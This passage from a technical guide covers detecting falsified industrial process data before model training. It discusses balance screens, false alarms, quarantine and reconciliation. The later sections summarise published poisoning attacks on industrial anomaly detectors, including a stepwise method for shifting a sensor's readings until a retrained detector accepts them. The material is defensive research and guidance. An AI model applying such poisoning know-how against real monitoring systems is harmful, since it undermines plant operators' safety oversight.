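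An ordinary chemical plant could use the same approach. Suppose 60 tonnes of product are missing from a store with 20 tanks, and someone has hidden the loss by overstating the closing stock by the same amount. An inspector measures five tanks chosen at random. If the falsifier overstated every tank by 3 tonnes, the five tanks together are 15 tonnes short, which scales up to 60 tonnes for the whole store. Subtracting 60 tonnes from the recorded closing stock reveals the loss in the balance.

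If the falsifier instead overstates one tank by the full 60 tonnes, the inspector has a 75% chance of finding nothing and a 25% chance of estimating a shortage of 240 tonnes. The estimate is still right on average, but its standard deviation is about 104 tonnes. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* describes how falsification makes both D and the D-corrected MUF more variable, because the result depends on which items the inspector samples.

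For flow data, a plant could clamp a portable meter onto a pipe on 30 randomly chosen days a year. If someone has falsified 36 days of the year's record, the sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them. With only three false days, the chance is about 23%. Any sample would include a small change made every day, but perhaps no single comparison would reveal it. If the daily differences between the meter and the record normally have a standard deviation of 1.5 kg/s, a falsification of 1 kg/s would usually pass a daily test, but the average of 30 differences would be about 3.7 standard deviations from zero. This assumes the portable meter has no bias.

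The falsifier must not know which days the plant checked. This is harder to ensure for an archive than for a live inspection, because someone editing the data months later could find the dates in a work order and leave those days alone. Whoever takes the measurements should therefore keep the results and the schedule outside the systems that the historian's users can access.

An analyst also can't remeasure last year's flow through the heater, because the water is gone. A nuclear inspector can often reweigh a container because the material is still there, but an analyst checking old data has to rely on whatever outside records survive.

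## Deciding which segments may train a model

The decision whether to train a model on segments the screen has flagged should depend partly on how many of the flags are correct, which may be surprisingly few.

### How many flags are false alarms

Suppose an analyst divides a year of data into 8,760 hourly segments, and 1% of them, about 88, contain falsified values. If the screen detects 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the genuine segments, it flags about 79 falsified segments and 434 genuine ones, so only 15% of the 513 flagged segments are falsified.

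Most flags are false alarms because genuine segments outnumber falsified ones by 99 to 1. If only 0.1% of the segments were falsified, the same screen would give about 8 correct flags and 438 false alarms. The analyst doesn't know the real percentage in advance, so a flag alone doesn't show how likely the segment is to be falsified. Screening does make the remaining data cleaner. When 1% of all segments are falsified, only about 9 of the 8,247 unflagged ones are, or 0.1%.

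A second check changes these numbers greatly. The table assumes that the second check has the same error rates as the screen and that its errors are independent of the screen's.

| Rule for flagging a segment | Falsified segments flagged | Genuine segments flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance screen alone | 79 | 434 | 15% |
| Both checks must fail | 71 | 22 | 77% |
| Either check may fail | 87 | 846 | 9% |

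Requiring both checks to fail removes 95% of the false alarms but misses another 8 falsified segments. The benefit depends on the two checks' errors being independent, so the second check should use different data, such as a customer's readings or manual tank measurements. Another test on the same residuals would often repeat the first test's mistakes. If half of the 434 genuine segments that failed the first check also failed the second, only about a quarter of the segments still flagged would be falsified.

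If hourly false alarms are independent, four in a row should occur about once in 18 years, but a falsification lasting several days would almost certainly produce such a run. A badly calibrated meter would too, so a run of alarms is good evidence of a real discrepancy but doesn't show its cause.

If the analyst applies the second check only to flagged segments, it will miss falsifications that preserve the balances. A random sample of the unflagged segments is worth checking too. If 1% of these segments contain a falsification, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

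### Discarding the segment

Discarding every flagged segment is quick and doesn't require the analyst to identify the false tag. In the example, it removes about 5% of the genuine data, which most models could be trained without if the losses were spread evenly. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends using anomaly detection to remove malicious or suspicious data points before training.

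False alarms tend to concentrate in rare operating conditions, because meters are often less accurate at unusual flows and balances are harder to close during load changes. Suppose the flowsheet ran at 130 kg/s for 60 hours in the year, and the false alarm rate was 40% in those hours. Discarding the flagged segments would remove 24 of the 60 hours, even though the loss over the whole year was about 5%.

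The hours an analyst would discard may be the ones that matter most. CISA says that safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture in industrial datasets and that operators' expertise is needed. NSA asks for representative training data, which conflicts with removing whatever looks statistically unusual. A falsifier could exploit this conflict by crudely altering one tag during every high-load hour. If the analyst discarded those hours, the model would have to extrapolate the plant's behavior at high load.

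Discarding flagged segments is reasonable if they come from common conditions and the analyst compares the data's range of operation before and after removing them. It is a poor choice if they are the only records of a rare condition.

### Quarantining it for investigation

Quarantine keeps a segment out of training while an analyst looks for the cause. It is the best default because the analyst can still restore a genuine segment or correct one with a known fault. NSA gives curators of web-scale datasets a similar choice between removing an item whose content has changed and flagging it for further review.

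The main problem with quarantine is the workload. Investigating all 513 segments at half an hour each would take an engineer more than six weeks, while the 93 that fail both checks would take just over one. If nobody investigates, quarantine has the same effect as discarding. A late project may also create pressure to release the data, so the analyst should decide in advance what evidence is enough to release a segment.

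The analyst can train the model with and without the quarantined segments to decide which to review first. If the predictions differ mainly at high load, the analyst should start with the high-load segments. But similar predictions don't prove that the segments are genuine, since the test data may not include the conditions where those segments affect the model.

### Dropping one tag

If only tag 2 is false, deleting the whole segment wastes five good records. The analyst can instead treat tag 2 as missing and calculate the flow of stream 2 from the other tags. In the flowsheet, the calculated flow has a standard deviation of 0.71 kg/s, so it is more precise than meter 2, provided the other five meters are sound.

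The screen may have flagged a meter whose record was not falsified, as with tag 6 in the coordinated case. The analyst should drop a tag only when evidence from outside the balances also points to it, such as a failed calibration or a protected record of the same flow. Without that evidence, every tag in the equivalent sets should stay in quarantine.

### Training on reconciled values

Reconciled values are a reasonable input for segments that have passed the screen, because they have less random error than raw ones. In a flagged segment, though, reconciliation spreads the error from the false value to other tags.

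The next table shows the heater's share of the feed that a model would learn from one segment, calculated as stream 2 divided by stream 1. The true value is 0.640, and there is no random noise.

| Falsification | Raw values | Reconciled values | After dropping the blamed tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag 2 up by 5 kg/s | 0.690 | 0.651 | 0.640 |
| Tags 1, 2 and 4 up by 5 kg/s | 0.657 | 0.660 | 0.657 |
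| Tags 2 and 4 up by 5, tags 3 and 5 down by 5 kg/s | 0.690 | 0.690 | 0.690 (no tag blamed) |

Reconciliation removes most of the error in the first case, makes it slightly worse in the second, and does nothing in the third. Even in the first case it can do harm. A model that calculated the share from tags 4 and 1 would learn the correct 0.640 from the raw data but 0.651 from the reconciled data. The analyst should keep the raw values for any later balance check and label the reconciled ones clearly.

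No published trial appears to have tested reconciliation as a filter for falsified records before training. *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference* (Zong, Jia and He, 2026) is the nearest work. Its method, designed for faulty, delayed and derived measurements, corrects a predictor's inputs without using balance equations. A language model first reads the plant's documents and describes what each tag measures and how the tags are related. A numerical model then estimates each tag's value from other suitable tags and moves a reading towards the estimate if the two differ by an unusually large amount.

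The method reduced prediction error by an average of 30.7% on real test data and 80.3% in tests with controlled corruption, across several forecasting and soft-sensing tasks. These figures don't show how much of the benefit comes from cleaner training data, because the predictor received corrected inputs both in training and in use. The method also needs clean data for calibration.

Before correcting a tag, the method subtracts the median disagreement of the other tags, so it corrects less when many tags disagree with their estimates at once. This is relevant to rare operating conditions, because a real change in operation might produce that pattern. The approach is sensible for faults, but it might also reduce the correction when someone has changed four of six tags together.

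### Records that separate a fault from falsification

Before releasing or correcting a quarantined segment, the analyst needs to know why the balances failed. Maintenance and calibration records are a good place to start. If meter 2 still reads 5 kg/s too high when a technician tests it, and the discrepancy began after its last service, a meter fault is the likely cause. If the meter reads correctly and nobody has repaired it since the discrepancy began, the analyst should check how its signal reached the training set.

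An old backup can help explain how a value became false. A fault in an instrument can't change values that the historian has already stored. So if a backup from April contains 64 kg/s for a time in March and the present archive contains 69, someone or some software changed the value after the backup. This may have been a legitimate correction, in which case there should be a record of who made it and why. If both copies contain 69, the false value predates the backup, and either a fault or an earlier falsification could explain it.

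NSA recommends controls that would make this kind of comparison routine:

- A cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from the data, shows whether a file has changed since someone calculated the code.
- The original data carry a digital signature, and whoever makes a later revision signs it.
- An append-only log records each change in a form that no single person can alter undetectably.
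- Software checks the training database's certificate at each training run. If the check fails, NSA says to abort the training and audit the database for changes.

CISA wants operators to work with model developers so that a data integrity programme covers AI systems. Its example of a model that predicts generator failures includes a requirement to log any access or change to the collected data. These controls, like a signature on an exported file, help only from the date they start.

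How a discrepancy changes over time is weaker evidence. The NSA advises that gradual changes in a model's accuracy and performance are more likely to indicate drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to indicate an attack. This may be useful for monitoring a working model, but an analyst should not clear an archived segment just because its discrepancy grew slowly. Fouling grows slowly, but so do the falsifications in the best-known experiments on industrial anomaly detectors.

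### Early experiments with gradual falsification

These experiments concern detectors that engineers retrain regularly as the plant changes. Such a detector learns from recent data that raised no alarm. An attacker who controls a sensor can therefore shift its readings a little at a time, until the detector accepts values it would once have rejected.

The first results suggested that poisoning a detector was difficult. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, reported that their detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks in data from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a scaled-down treatment plant in Singapore. The data include periods of normal operation and deliberate attack.

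Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) reached a different conclusion a year later in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, which simulated seven SWaT attacks that falsified a tank level. Their simpler algorithm starts with normal readings and moves them partway toward the readings the attack will need. If the detector accepts the altered readings, they enter the training data, the detector retrains, and the algorithm takes another step. If the detector raises an alarm, the algorithm tries a smaller step.

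This succeeded for all seven attacks when the detector examined two successive readings at a time, and for six of the seven when it examined 10, 20 or 30. The attacker controlled only one sensor but knew everything about the detector. Some attacks needed only one or two false samples, each a series of readings. But in many tests with artificial signals, the attacker needed several times as many false samples as the original training set contained, and adding that many unnoticed would be hard in a real plant.

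Kravchik and colleagues tested three defences. Lower alarm thresholds and longer sequences of readings both made poisoning harder. The third defence ran two detectors together, one using short sequences and the other longer ones. In the hardest test with artificial signals, poisoning took 8 false samples against one detector and 5 against the other, but 62 against the pair.

These tests used stored data, so the plant could not react. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) therefore used a simulation of a chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. Falsifying one flow reading made the controllers move valves, which changed the levels in other vessels. The attackers had to train a neural network to predict those effects, or the detector would have noticed them. With the network, they poisoned the detector for all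 four attacks tested, using 4 to 11 false samples.

### Contamination in an offline training set

An archive is different because the model learns from it all at once. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, studied this case with SWaT data. They trained 11 detectors on normal records only, then repeated the training after contaminating those records in three ways:

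- Random injection adds randomly chosen attack records and treats them as normal, as might happen if labels were missing.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- Feature noise adds small random errors to some of the normal records, as a stand-in for a compromised historian or a processing fault.

Ozbek and colleagues set the contamination at 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set. They kept the data for setting alarm thresholds and for the final test clean, and averaged each result over three runs. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attack records detected, and has a maximum of 1.

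| Detector | How it judges a reading | F1 with clean training data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 successive readings | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Density of nearby training data | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based | Angles to nearby training data | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one reading | 0.867 | 0.302 |
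| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the fifth-nearest training reading | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | Position relative to a learned boundary | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal components | Departure from the main patterns of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Histogram | Rarity of each tag's value | 0.771 | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based | Distance from clusters, and their size | 0.754 | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Ease of separating it with random splits | 0.733 | 0.000 |
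| Minimum covariance | Distance from a robust centre | 0.726 | 0.126 |

Random injection did the most damage at low contamination levels. At 1%, it reduced the LSTM autoencoder's score from 0.881 to about 0.440 and the angle-based detector's from 0.874 to about 0.305. The principal component detector was much more stable, and its worst score, about 0.77, was better than the isolation forest's score with clean data. An engineer who chose a detector only by its score with clean data could therefore choose one whose score drops sharply with a small amount of contamination.

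The result makes sense for detectors that compare a new reading with its nearest neighbours, because one attack record in the training set can make a similar attack look normal, however many genuine records surround it. But the test may exaggerate the effect. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues divided the records at random, so almost identical records from neighbouring moments in the same attack could enter both the training set and the test set.

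Feature noise had little effect, but this result is almost no guide to the effects of deliberate falsification. The noise had a standard deviation of only 15% of each tag's normal variation and was as likely to raise a value as to lower it. Ozbek and colleagues say the result does not extend to biased, coordinated or persistent corruption.

For a model that estimates a plant relationship, the operating conditions in which false records occur can matter more than the number of false records. If someone raises tag 2 by 5 kg/s in 88 ordinary hours of the year, the average heater share rises only from 0.64 to 0.6405. But suppose the 88 falsified hours are instead the only ones at a feed of 130 kg/s, where the true share is 0.58. A model that can represent high load separately would then learn a share of 0.618 at that feed. The analyst should therefore judge contamination within each operating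 condition as well as over the whole archive.

### What a balance check could see

A balance check would respond differently to the contamination in these experiments because gradually falsifying one redundant tag creates a growing residual. A neural network retrained on the falsified data can come to classify the change as normal, but retraining cannot change the requirement that mass in equals mass out. The analyst would lose this advantage by re-estimating Σ or the usual imbalance from recent data each time instead of keeping the estimates from the verified period.

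One SWaT attack raises a recorded tank level by 1 mm every second. In the 500 m² feed tank from the dynamic example, that would imply an extra inflow of 500 kg/s, five times the plant's normal feed, so a dynamic balance would flag it almost at once. But Kravchik and colleagues point out that attackers may be able to reach all the related sensors, which often share a location, a level of protection and a supplier.

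Some injected attack records contain false sensor readings, which may break a balance even if the record is close to the average normal one. Others may be true records of harmful operation. If an intruder opens a valve and the meters correctly record the result, every balance closes, so the analyst needs the incident log to exclude these records.

Independent noise in every tag is easier for a balance check to find. For a flow that normally varies with a standard deviation of 10 kg/s, the noise that Ozbek and colleagues added would be 1.5 kg/s. If all six flowsheet tags had noise of that size, the global test would flag about 57% of snapshots instead of 5%. So the contamination that did the least harm to the detectors could be among the easiest to find.

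### Testing the screen with planted falsifications

An analyst can measure how well a screen works by running it on a copy of verified data that contains planted falsifications. The analyst should set Σ and the thresholds on one part of the verified period and test the screen on a separate part, which contains the falsifications. Both parts should consist of continuous stretches of time, so that neighbouring records don't appear in both. Someone else should plant the falsifications and keep the list of them from the analyst until the screening is finished.

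The planted changes should cover the main ways of misleading the screen:

- A constant error in one tag, at several sizes from half a standard deviation upwards.
- A slow drift in one tag.
- Equal changes to three tags that make an honest fourth one look faulty.
- A balance-preserving change, which the balance tests should miss.
- A replay of older data.
- Shuffled or biased laboratory results.

Some planted segments should fall in rare operating conditions. The analyst should report the detection rate for each type and size, because an overall average depends mainly on how many easy cases the test includes. The analyst should also report false alarms separately for each operating condition. A handful of examples is not enough, because even with 100 planted segments of one type, an observed detection rate of 90% has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

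The analyst should then train the same kind of model on four versions of the data: the unaltered data, the altered data, and a screened version of each. Comparing the two models trained on unaltered data shows how much losing genuine data hurts performance, while comparing the two trained on altered data shows how much the screen helps. The analyst should use the same verified, unaltered data for the final test of all four models.

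For example, suppose someone alters 100 of 1,000 hours, and the analyst discards every flagged hour. The false alarm rate is 5%, and the true heater share is 0.640. If the alteration changes tag 2 by 5 kg/s and the screen detects 90% of the altered hours, the average share falls from 0.645 before screening to 0.6406 after it. If the alteration moves 5 kg/s of recorded flow from the bypass to the heater and preserves every balance, the screen flags 5% of the altered hours, the same rate as for genuine hours, so the model learns a share of 0.645 with or without the screen.

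An analyst can imitate an edited archive by planting changes in stored data, but testing a falsified live signal requires a simulation of the plant, because the plant would react to the false readings. The analyst should also vary when the falsification begins. In the Tennessee Eastman experiments, whether the same false readings shut the plant down depended on the plant's state when they started.
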